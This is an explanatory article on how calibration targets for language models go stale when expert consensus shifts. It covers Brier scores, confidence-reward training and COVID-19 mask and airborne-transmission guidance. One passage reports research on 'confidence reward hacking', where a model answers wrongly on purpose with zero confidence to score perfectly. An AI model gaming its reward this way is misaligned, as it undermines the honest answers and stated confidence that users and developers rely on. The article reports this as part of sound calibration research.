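# Stale calibration targets when expert consensus shifts after a model's training

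## What a calibration target is and how it goes out of date

Developers can train language models to attach an appropriate degree of confidence to an answer, either as a number or in words like "probably". When a question has a known answer, this training is fairly simple because a program can check whether the model got it right. Many questions that matter to people have no answer that anyone can look up, so developers often base the right level of confidence on what experts, official bodies or the public thought at the time.

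Suppose a user asks, "Does wearing a mask in public slow the spread of this virus?" When the developer gathered the training data, 20% of surveyed experts accepted the claim that it does, and the developer trained the model to answer with 20% confidence. That figure is a calibration target, the probability used in training or evaluation as the right one for a model to express about a claim. A year later, new studies have appeared and 90% of experts accept the claim. This kind of change is called consensus drift. The studies came out after the model's training cutoff, the latest date well represented in its training data, so the model still answers with 20% confidence, and its target is now stale. These numbers are invented, but real opinion can change as sharply, as official advice on masks did in 2020.

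### Scoring a stated confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. The most common summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A perfect score is zero, but a model can get it by giving every answer the same confidence, if that confidence equals its overall accuracy.

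The Brier score for a single answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 on a true claim and 0.81 on a false one.

Squaring the difference makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Absolute difference lacks this property. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a forecaster who states 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one who exaggerates to 1.0 has an expected error of only 0.30. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who states 0.7 does better, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for the one who exaggerates.

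Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this property to train stated confidence directly. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as real knowledge, and the model loses nothing by claiming certainty every time. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and changed the reward to

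R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with certainty earns 1, and a wrong answer given with certainty earns −1. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Both halves of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from this expression. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

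The second half needs proof because the Brier score without the correctness term fails it. A model could answer wrongly on purpose, state zero confidence, and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and found that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward allows it.

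Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. ECE was 0.03, against 0.37 for the same model trained on correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly unchanged (62.1% against 63.0%). On six datasets not used in training, ECE was much lower than the correctness-only model's (0.21 against 0.46) but still large.

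The whole method depends on c. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. For HotpotQA, a program compares the model's answer with a stored string to determine c, but the question about masks has no stored string.

### Why designers borrow opinion

Economists have studied a version of this problem in people for some time. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check. Two of his examples, causal claims and long-term forecasts, apply directly to models. A government that closes schools never sees what would have happened had it kept them open, so it cannot compare an expert's estimate of the effect with the truth. The outcome of a long-term forecast may not be known until everyone involved has died.

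Whether masks slow the spread of a virus is a causal question that no single event settles, and competent people weigh the accumulating trials and observational studies differently. Even for forecasting questions that do resolve, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse and delayed. It adds that rewarding a model on one realized outcome can teach the model to rationalize that outcome.

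When the truth is unavailable, the natural substitute is other people's judgement. Lehmann describes proxy scoring, which scores each person's estimate against a combination of everyone's estimates, such as the mean. Reciprocal scoring compares the median of one group with the median of another, and researchers have used it to estimate how different policies affected COVID-19 deaths. In a trial with 1,284 participants, people rewarded for predicting a skilled team's forecasts gave more accurate estimates than people simply asked for their own. Lehmann still considers the overall evidence for these methods limited and weak, and thinks scoring against the truth is better wherever it is available.

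Rewarding agreement is known to discourage the use of knowledge that others may lack. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph they are labeling. If the reward depends on matching another person's label, the safe answer is "lynx". Similarly, a model trained to match expert opinion receives a lower reward if it acts on good evidence in its training data that most experts have not yet taken in.

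*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that a score against a proxy reflects accuracy as long as the proxy is an unbiased stand-in for the true distribution. Expert opinion might roughly meet that condition on the day of the survey. Once the evidence has shifted, the stored survey is wrong by the size of the shift, and a score against it is no longer guaranteed to reflect accuracy.

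Language-model researchers use human opinion as a target for the same reason as the economists. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) treats the true confidence values for its questions as unobservable and uses the pooled probabilities of human forecasters instead. The paper justifies this on the grounds that these probabilities reflect the chance of an event at a specific moment. That is reasonable, but it also means that every target in the dataset is tied to a particular date.

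Designers sometimes use expert opinion as a calibration target more out of habit than necessity. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that developers of medical AI treat human opinions and clinical guidelines as ground truth even where better data exist. Among the general-purpose medical models they surveyed, only small ones built on electronic health records had trained on real treatment outcomes, meaning records that pair the treatment patients received with what happened to them afterwards. So before using expert opinion as the target for a contested question, a designer should probably check whether there are data that could score the answers.

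### Five kinds of target

An outcome target comes from how a question turned out. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reads a question about a future event and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, the model receives the negative of its Brier score as a reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward in a live setting and saves a new version of the model after each day of training.

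A graded-evidence target comes from a formal rating of how strong the evidence for a claim is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, attaches phrases such as "high confidence" to its findings. *ClimateX* (2023) compiled these findings and their confidence levels into a dataset, and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) added ratings from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency.

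An expert-opinion target is the share of surveyed experts who accept a claim, or the average probability they give it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that could be used as targets. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, was 70%. If no such event happens, the question stays open until 2051, so a developer who wants a target today has little to use except forecasts like these. The choice of panel changes that target by eight percentage points.

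An official-guidance target comes from what a public body states or recommends. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), Harris, Grayson and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency produced 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 government documents, using each document's answer as the correct one. The benchmark marks answers right or wrong without collecting probabilities, so in effect it treats the guidance as certain. The team automated the question-writing partly because public bodies revise their advice so often, and removed questions based on withdrawn documents.

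A single dataset can contain several types of target. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) grades models against BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference that summarizes guidelines and evidence, and uses expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal. Bergamaschi and colleagues also wrote 630 test cases from recommendations that had changed since December 2025, so they can measure a target's age.

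A public-opinion target comes from the distribution of answers given by the public or by a crowd of annotators. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 3,362 survey questions to reproduce how different groups answered, and cut the gap between model and human answers by up to 46%. The aim was to predict survey results, so the public's answers were the right target. They become a questionable target only if someone reads a model's prediction that 60% of people agree with a claim as a 60% chance that the claim is correct.

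### When the people behind the target disagree

Most of these types raise a further problem, which researchers first met in text classification. They usually collected labels from several annotators, took the majority label as correct, and measured calibration against it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues argued in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that measuring calibration this way makes no sense where people have real grounds to disagree.

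The argument uses an imaginary perfect classifier, the oracle, which reproduces the human distribution exactly. If 60 of 100 annotators choose a label, the oracle gives it 0.6. Its top choice is always the majority label, so its measured accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is lower because people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error. To get a perfect score, the oracle would have to assign 100% confidence to its top choice, even on items where 40 of 100 annotators chose another label.

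Baan and colleagues confirmed this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the period, had a better ECE, 0.14, even though it matched the majority only 74% of the time.

"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" proposes measuring calibration one item at a time, by comparing the model's probabilities for all the labels with the share of people who chose each one. Its strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people split 60/30/10 over three labels and a model gives 90/5/5, the error is 0.3. Of the two looser measures, one compares only the ranking of the labels and the other only the overall degree of indecision. A model that reproduces the human distribution exactly scores perfectly on all three.

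Whether a correction appears to work depends on the measure. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which is almost perfect calibration by that measure. On the item-level measure, which compares the model's probabilities with what people thought, the average error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

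Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, still cite this point as a reason not to rely on ECE where labels vary. In their experiments on images of digits, training on the spread of human judgements improved calibration most on the difficult images.

The item-level measure, though, assumes that people's answers will stay the same, which is a riskier assumption for contested claims than for digits or sentence pairs. The human distribution reflects only the people who answered, at the time they answered. A smudged 7 will probably look just as ambiguous to next year's annotators, but their answers about how a virus spreads may be different. A model that perfectly matches the old distribution will still get a perfect score against it.

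### What a stale target costs

The Brier score gives the size of the loss. Let p be the right probability for a claim and q the one the model states. With probability p the claim is true and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is false and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty in the claim itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second term is the expected loss added by stating q when the right figure is p. Tan and colleagues define a general version, the miscalibration penalty, as the expected reward lost by stating the wrong confidence. For the Brier score, this penalty is exactly (q − p)².

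If the claim has no settled outcome, p has to mean the probability that the present evidence warrants, which is hard to know. The formula still applies, and it gives the score one should expect if the matter were ever settled.

The model from the opening example still assigns a probability of 0.2 when the right probability has become 0.9. A second model hedges at 0.5. The figures below are illustrative.

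| Stated confidence q | Cost if the right probability is now 0.9 | Cost if it is still 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the old target) | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 (a hedge) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 (the new consensus) | 0 | 0.49 |

After the reversal, the hedge's loss is about a third of the old target's. If nothing has changed, the hedge has a loss of 0.09, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a reversal was. Because errors are squared, small drifts matter little. A target that is off by 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while a full reversal of 0.7 has a loss of 0.49, which is 49 times as large. Someone with limited time to check old targets should start with claims that could reverse, before those that might shift slightly.

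The training loss doesn't show when a target has gone out of date. If the developer scores the model against a stored target t, the penalty is (q − t)², which is zero when the model repeats t. The model will also score well on test questions collected in the same month as the target. A proper scoring rule trains a model to match whatever process produced the labels, so if that process was a survey from two years ago, a well-trained model will match that survey.

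### Reporting opinion and matching the evidence

So far p has meant "the right probability", which is ambiguous. A user who asks about masks may want to know what experts now think, or how likely it is that masks work. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) found the same ambiguity across research on language systems. Some researchers read a model's probability as its confidence of being right, and others read it as the share of people who would give that answer. An even spread of probability over the options might therefore mean that people are split, or that the model is completely uncertain. Because one number cannot represent both kinds of uncertainty, the paper recommends representing them separately.

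A model can be wrong about what experts believe but right about what the evidence supports, or the reverse. Suppose strong new trials warrant a confidence of 0.9 in a claim, but most experts have not yet updated their views and only 20% accept it. A model that tells the user "about 20% of experts accept this" is correct. If it also adopts 0.2 as its own confidence, it is badly wrong about the evidence, and a new survey would not help because it would also find 20% acceptance.

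Expert opinion may later catch up with the evidence. A model might then assign the claim a probability of 0.9, which the trials support, and still report that most experts doubt it, because most did when the model was trained. That report is out of date, though the probability is still sound. Surveyed opinion can also change when the evidence hasn't, for instance because the later survey recruited a different panel. A target taken from the earlier survey is then stale as a report of opinion, but no worse than before as a measure of the evidence.

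What experts believe and what the evidence supports tend to change together, since new evidence is a common reason for experts to change their minds. This is presumably why people treat them as the same target. Developers do sometimes choose between them explicitly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution that asks Claude for uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. That puts the evidence ahead of official guidance. It leaves open how to score the result, because someone still has to judge what the evidence warrants on a question with no settled outcome, and that judgement will also reflect what was known when it was made.

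## Masks and airborne transmission in 2020 and 2021

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful case for studying stale targets because official bodies dated their statements and changed them several times within two years. Two claims are worth following through that period. The mask claim is that widespread mask wearing in public slows the spread of the virus. The air claim is that people often catch the virus by breathing in particles that float in the air. Keeping the wording of both claims fixed helps separate real changes of opinion from changes in advice or vocabulary.

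### Advice on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. *Social Media, Public Health, and Community Mitigation of COVID-19* (Basch, Basch and colleagues, 2022) quotes the message, in which Adams wrote that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the virus, and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. CBS News, in *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns, US Surgeon General Wants Americans To Stop Buying Face Masks*, reported the message as a response to shortages. Two days earlier the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had posted on Facebook that only health workers treating COVID-19 patients, people who were ill with it and some of their carers needed masks.

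The CDC reversed this on 3 April and recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings in public places where keeping a distance was difficult. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) cited recent studies showing that many infected people had no symptoms.

The World Health Organization (WHO) took two months longer to recommend masks for the public. It first advised that healthy people did not need a medical mask, since no evidence showed that masks protected them. On 6 April it considered masks for the general public, but noted that the evidence was limited and that health workers should have priority for medical masks. On 5 June, its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) recommended that, where the virus was spreading in the community, governments encourage the public to wear masks in specific situations, such as on public transport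 and in shops.

On 13 May 2021 the US CDC told fully vaccinated people they could go without masks in most settings. In late July, as the more contagious Delta variant spread, it advised them to wear masks indoors again in areas of high transmission.

### Statements on how the virus spreads

At a press conference on 11 February 2020, WHO's Director-General said that the virus was airborne. He soon corrected himself, saying he had used a military word and meant that the virus spread by droplets. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) includes this episode in a case study of WHO's position.

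WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020), a graphic posted on Twitter on 28 March, stated that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" and that the droplets carrying it are too heavy to hang in the air. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief published the next day, said that airborne transmission might be possible during certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. A developer who took the calibration target from the graphic would therefore have recorded more certainty than WHO's technical staff expressed in the brief.

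In early July 2020, 238 scientists published an open letter arguing that infected people release the virus in particles small enough to travel long distances in air. Three days later, WHO published a new brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). It stated that nobody had demonstrated transmission through the aerosols (fine airborne particles) that people produce by breathing and talking, but that short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out".

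In September 2020 the CDC posted text on its website accepting airborne transmission and removed it three days later, according to Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. In an October brief, the CDC attributed most infections to close contact rather than airborne transmission. It accepted that airborne spread was possible in special circumstances, such as long exposure in a badly ventilated room where people were singing or exercising. WHO took a similar position in December.

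WHO and the CDC both went further in spring 2021. WHO stated on 30 April that transmission through aerosols was important, though it avoided the word "airborne", and the CDC acknowledged the importance of inhaling aerosols on 7 May. WHO did not use the word on a public web page until 23 December 2021, in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021). The page describes infection by particles inhaled at conversational distance as short-range airborne transmission, and infection by particles that linger or travel farther indoors as long-range airborne transmission.

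### What a model would have learned at each cutoff

The table lists the targets a developer could have collected at five hypothetical training cutoffs. A dash marks a cell with no dated survey figure.

| Cutoff (end of month) | Official guidance on the mask claim | Official guidance on the air claim | Expert opinion on either claim | Public opinion on either claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | CDC and WHO: healthy people do not need masks | WHO: not airborne, except possibly during some medical procedures | — | — |
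| May 2020 | CDC: wear a cloth covering. WHO: limited evidence, keep medical masks for health workers | WHO: unchanged | — | Masks: 76% of Americans wore one (behavior, not belief) |
| August 2020 | CDC and WHO: wear masks in specified public settings | WHO: not demonstrated, but not ruled out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms | — | — |
| June 2021 | WHO: wear masks. CDC: the same, except for vaccinated people in most settings | CDC and WHO: inhaling aerosols is an important route | — | — |
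| January 2022 | WHO: wear masks, especially indoors. CDC: the same, including vaccinated people where transmission is high | WHO: airborne at both short and long range | — | — |

None of the official statements includes a probability, so the developer must choose one. Suppose the developer records the March 2020 wording, "NOT airborne", as 5% and the July 2020 wording as 40%, and the right figure by January 2022 is 95%. The added Brier loss is then 0.81 for a model with the March 2020 cutoff and 0.30 for one with the August 2020 cutoff. These percentages are invented, but any reasonable conversion would assign different probabilities to the March and July wordings.

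A calibration target depends on the official body chosen as well as the date. *How Covid-19 spreads* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Tomlinson, 2022) points out that English advice in March 2020 concentrated on handwashing and cleaning surfaces. That month, the Japanese Prime Minister's office asked people to avoid poorly ventilated, crowded places where people talked at close range. It added that it did not yet have enough evidence to say how much this would help. A target based on Japanese guidance would have given a moderate probability to the claim that Covid-19 spreads through the air, almost two years before WHO used the word "airborne" on its website.

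The expert column is empty because public letters don't show what share of experts hold a view. The 238 signatories of the July 2020 letter volunteered their names, and nobody counted the experts who read it and disagreed. In March 2021, a Quebec labor tribunal cited an emerging scientific consensus when it ruled that nurses needed better protection against airborne virus. In a public letter, 109 health professionals then disputed the ruling's scientific basis. Most of them were doctors and nurses with backgrounds in infectious disease, while the 238 were aerosol scientists. A survey of either profession would probably have produced a high-confidence target, and the two targets would have been far apart.

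Data on the public are almost as scarce. Laurent-Simpson (2023), in *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, cites figures showing that 62% of Americans wore masks within days of the CDC's April 2020 recommendation and 76% did a month later. Those figures measure behavior, which can differ from belief, since some people wear a mask only because a shop requires it and others think masks work but cannot get one. Laurent-Simpson's own analysis of 1,042 posts on the CDC's Facebook page found people who had worn masks before the agency recommended them and people who still refused afterwards. Both groups based their decisions on what they had read for themselves.

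Social media provides far more text but doesn't solve the problem. *COVID-19 Health Beliefs Regarding Mask Wearing and Vaccinations on Twitter* (Ke, Neeley-Tass and colleagues, 2022) sorted almost 60 million tweets about masks by the type of belief they expressed. Its category for perceived barriers includes both complaints that masks are unpleasant and statements that masks don't work. Someone who finds masks uncomfortable may still believe they work, so the share of tweets in that category cannot serve as a target for the mask claim.

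### Why the advice changed

New evidence explains part of the American reversal on masks. In Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*, Adams says that the best evidence available in February did not suggest that a mask would do much to protect a healthy wearer from the virus. The CDC then learned that up to 25% of infected people might have no symptoms. If people can unknowingly spread the virus, asking only the sick to wear masks will miss many who spread it.

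This evidence concerned who was infectious and had little bearing on how well a mask protects its wearer, the subject of Adams's February message. CDC's *Cloth Face Coverings*, a set of questions and answers for the public, describes the new advice as a way to protect the people around a wearer who is infected without symptoms. Someone could believe without contradiction that cloth masks do little for the wearer but protect others. A dataset that files both claims under "Do masks work?" will show a complete reversal, even though the claims were partly about different things.

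Supply also mattered. A simple model shows how it can change a recommendation while belief stays the same. Let p be the probability that masks slow the spread, B the benefit if they do, and C the cost of recommending them, including the harm done when the public buys masks that hospitals need. A body that weighs these sensibly recommends masks when

pB > C, or equivalently p > C/B

Suppose p is 0.4 throughout and B is 10. During a shortage C is 5, so the threshold C/B is 0.5 and the body advises against masks. Once people can make cloth masks at home, C falls to 1 and the threshold to 0.1, so the body recommends them. Vaccination then lowers B to 2 for vaccinated people, which raises their threshold to 0.5, and the body drops the advice for them. A more contagious variant raises B to 5 and lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the advice returns. These invented numbers reproduce all the American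 changes without any change in p. A target that scored each recommendation as 1 and each withdrawal as 0 would have reversed three times.

A recommendation is therefore a poor proxy for a belief, because it shows only that p was above some threshold. If the threshold is low, p could have almost any value. In June 2020, for example, WHO advised governments to encourage mask wearing, while stating that high-quality or direct evidence did not yet support widespread use by healthy people. Its reasons were observational evidence, spread by people without symptoms, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance. A model trained on the recommendation alone would have learned a level of confidence that WHO had explicitly said it lacked.

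Advice and stated belief diverged on airborne transmission too. WHO noted in its brief of 29 March 2020 that the CDC and its European counterpart already recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, while the CDC was telling the public mainly about droplets. In July, WHO recommended good ventilation in any closed setting even though it considered ordinary aerosol transmission undemonstrated. Precautions can make sense at a probability of 10% if an infection is harmful enough, so neither recommendation can be converted into a probability that the virus was airborne.

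The third cause was vocabulary. WHO's July 2020 brief defined airborne transmission as spread by aerosols that remain infectious over long distances and times, and counted only particles smaller than 5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) as aerosols. By that definition, inhaling the virus from a companion across a small table did not necessarily count as airborne transmission. Aerosol scientists Jose Jimenez and Linsey Marr objected at the time that much larger particles also contribute to infection. Tuoi Tre News (2020) reported their proposal to distinguish droplets from aerosols by how the infection occurs rather than by size. The CDC added to the confusion by often using "respiratory droplet", a term usually associated with large particles that fall quickly, when it meant aerosols.

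WHO began a consultation on these terms in November 2021. According to Ford, Hurwitz and colleagues (2024) in *Evolution of WHO COVID-19 mask guidelines amid intense demands for rapid advice*, the experts involved eventually agreed to speak of "infectious respiratory particles" of any size. They also adopted "transmission through the air" as an umbrella term for both airborne transmission and droplets landing directly on a person's eyes, nose or mouth. Under the new usage, even someone who held the strict droplet theory of March 2020 would have to agree that COVID-19 is transmitted through the air. A dataset that compares answers to that question from 2020 and 2025 would show consensus drift caused partly by the change in definition.

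### Dating WHO's recognition of airborne spread

Anyone labeling data on whether COVID-19 spreads through the air needs a date for WHO's change of position, but published accounts differ by 17 months. The July 2020 brief alone produced opposite headlines. India Today NE's *WHO acknowledges 'airborne transmission' of Covid-19 with new guidelines* presents it as the turning point. WHYY, a public radio station in Philadelphia, covered the same brief under a headline calling aerosolized particles an unlikely source of significant transmission. The brief partly supports both readings, because it left open the possibility of short-range aerosol spread but still described droplets and contact as the main routes.

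Later dates are also defensible. Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022), summarizing a *Nature* feature, dates WHO's first acknowledgement that aerosols could transmit the virus to 20 October 2020. Evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) cites a December 2020 WHO summary stating that aerosol transmission could occur outside medical facilities in specific settings. The news digest Inshorts reported the spring 2021 wording as an update that included the possibility of airborne transmission. Jimenez and colleagues regard the December 2021 web page as WHO's first clear statement, and note that the word "airborne" was still almost absent from WHO's other public communications in March 2022.

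These accounts disagree mainly about what counts as recognition. October 2020 is a reasonable date for when the WHO accepted that aerosol spread can happen, April 2021 for when it treated that spread as important, and December 2021 for when it called the virus airborne. The air claim is about how often people catch the virus this way, so April 2021 is probably the best date for it. A labeler who records only "WHO recognized airborne transmission" and a date leaves out the information needed to choose among the three.

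### The dispute over the delay

Ford and colleagues, several of whom work for WHO, describe WHO's mask guidance as following the evidence as it grew. WHO issued 21 updates on masks between January 2020 and October 2023. The earliest relied on experience with SARS and MERS, two severe diseases caused by related viruses, and on a 2011 review of other respiratory infections. Observational studies of COVID-19 itself began to inform the guidance in April 2020. In June, WHO commissioned a systematic review to be updated as studies appeared and set up a guideline group with 33 members from 22 countries. In August, WHO brought in experts on ventilation and airborne particles.

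Two papers by critics of WHO argue instead that doctrine delayed acceptance of evidence that was already available. Jimenez and colleagues trace the doctrine to Charles Chapin, an American public health official who argued in 1910 that most diseases spread by contact and droplets. Chapin was reacting against the old belief that disease came from bad air, and his view became so dominant that for half a century specialists considered airborne spread negligible for every major respiratory disease. Researchers showed in 1962 that tuberculosis was airborne, but specialists continued to presume that respiratory diseases generally spread by droplets.

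Greenhalgh and colleagues report that most members of WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital clinicians who were reluctant to consider evidence other than randomized trials. A 2020 article by members of that group supported the droplet theory with reports on one family, one hospital patient and one flight. Greenhalgh and colleagues also identify an error in several official documents, which took frequent infection at close range as evidence for droplets even though aerosols are also most likely to infect people at close range.

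All of these authors were close to the dispute. Mitchell Schwaber, a co-author of the WHO account, advised WHO and has said publicly that nobody "dropped the ball". Jimenez and Marr had pressed WHO to change its position. The two critical papers are not independent of each other, because Trisha Greenhalgh is an author of both. The accounts also differ in focus, with Ford and colleagues writing mainly about masks, where direct evidence really was scarce in early 2020, and the critics mainly about transmission.

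WHO's July 2020 brief supports the critics on transmission. In it, WHO acknowledged that no report had directly demonstrated infection from contaminated surfaces, yet considered that route likely because surfaces near patients carried the virus and related viruses spread that way. For aerosols, WHO gave weight to the lack of direct demonstration and asked for more research. It had some grounds for caution, since by its account no study had yet found viable virus in air samples, and in some reports health workers using droplet precautions had avoided infection. Even so, it asked for stronger evidence about air than about surfaces. Japan's March 2020 advice also shows that a government could act on the early outbreaks without claiming proof.

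The dispute affects how a developer should repair an old target. Collecting newer statements would be enough if WHO's statements matched the evidence of their time, but not if the critics are right. A developer who checked WHO's position every month during 2020 would have found only small changes and kept the target low. The critics' account fits the claim about airborne transmission better, since the guidance lagged the evidence for much of that year.

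### The mask trials

Expert opinion on airborne transmission moved mostly in one direction, but the change on masks was not a simple correction of an error. Ford and colleagues list two large randomized trials of community masking against COVID-19, one in Denmark and one in Bangladesh.

The Danish trial enrolled about 6,000 adults in spring 2020, when few people in Denmark wore masks. Researchers gave half of them surgical masks to wear outside the home. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group had become infected, compared with 2.1% of the control group. The confidence interval ran from a 46% reduction in infection to a 23% increase, so the result was compatible with useful protection or with none. The trial measured only whether masks protected the wearer, so it could not test the main reason the CDC had given for its April advice.

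The trial in Bangladesh came closer to testing the mask claim because it randomized whole villages, 600 in all, with about 342,000 adults. Free masks and a promotion campaign raised mask wearing from 13% to 42%. The share of adults with symptoms and a positive blood test for the virus was 0.76% in the control villages and 0.68% in the villages given masks, a reduction of about 9% after statistical adjustment. The reduction was about 11% in villages given surgical masks, but the result for cloth masks was inconclusive. Most people in the villages given masks still didn't wear them, so the trial did not measure the effect of near-universal wearing.

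In January 2023 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The review pooled trials of medical masks in the community, many of them conducted before the pandemic on influenza and other illnesses. The risk of an illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 with masks was 0.95 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09, from nine trials with about 277,000 participants). For laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19, the ratio was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42, from six trials with about 14,000 participants). The reviewers concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference.

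The Cochrane review examined whether promoting mask wearing slows the spread of viruses, and its results were inconclusive, according to Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser. She said the many commentators who took it to mean that masks do not work had read it inaccurately. Many participants who received masks did not wear them consistently. The difference between masks and mask promotion matters for a calibration target, because masks could block the virus well even if a campaign to promote them failed.

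A model trained on the review's main conclusion would give the mask claim a low probability, while one trained on WHO's December 2021 advice to wear a mask indoors would give it a high one, although the two documents are only 13 months apart. The trials are compatible with a modest benefit from promoting masks and leave the effect of consistent, widespread wearing largely unmeasured, so they fit neither extreme well.

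## Estimating which targets will go stale soonest

A developer with thousands of stored targets can rarely recheck them all, so it helps to estimate which ones are probably wrong by now and how much the errors matter. Medical researchers have measured how long official recommendations last, and survey researchers have measured how fast public opinion changes. No study appears to compare the five types of target directly, so any ranking must combine measurements of different things.

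### Expected cost and survival probability

A target's survival probability, S(t), is the chance that it still holds at age t. If opinion has moved by an amount d, the added Brier loss is d². The expected cost of an old target is therefore roughly

(1 − S(t)) × d²

Suppose a target about a drug's side effects has a 60% chance of still holding, and a typical change would move the right probability by 0.2. Its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.2², or 0.016. Another target, about whether a standard treatment works at all, has a 95% chance of still holding, but a reversal would move the right probability by 0.7. Its expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.7², or about 0.025. The developer should check the treatment target first, even though it is only one-eighth as likely to have changed.

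If the possible moves differ in size, d² should be the average of the squared moves. If half of all changes are 0.1 and half are 0.7, d² is 0.25, whereas squaring the average move gives only 0.16. Each move should be the net change, because an old target can become right again if opinion moves and then returns, as American mask advice for vaccinated people partly did in 2021.

The formula also assumes that the source was right on the day of collection. A source that takes time to register new evidence may already have been behind. If it registers every change L years late, a target collected today reflects the evidence of L years ago, and the expected cost becomes

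(1 − S(t + L)) × d²

where S now describes how long the evidence stays the same. Suppose the evidence has a 10% chance of changing each year and the source is one year late. A two-year-old target then has a 27% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.9³), compared with 19% if the source had no lag. Collecting the target again removes the two years but not the lag, so a brand-new target still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

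### How long official recommendations last

The best data on how long expert recommendations last come from medicine, where public bodies number and date them. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022. They came from 26 guidelines by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. These were living guidelines, meaning that NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and could revise one recommendation without reopening the rest. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it.

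Recommendations about drugs had a median life of 335 days, compared with 739 days for those about how to organize services and 775 days for those about other interventions, such as respiratory support.

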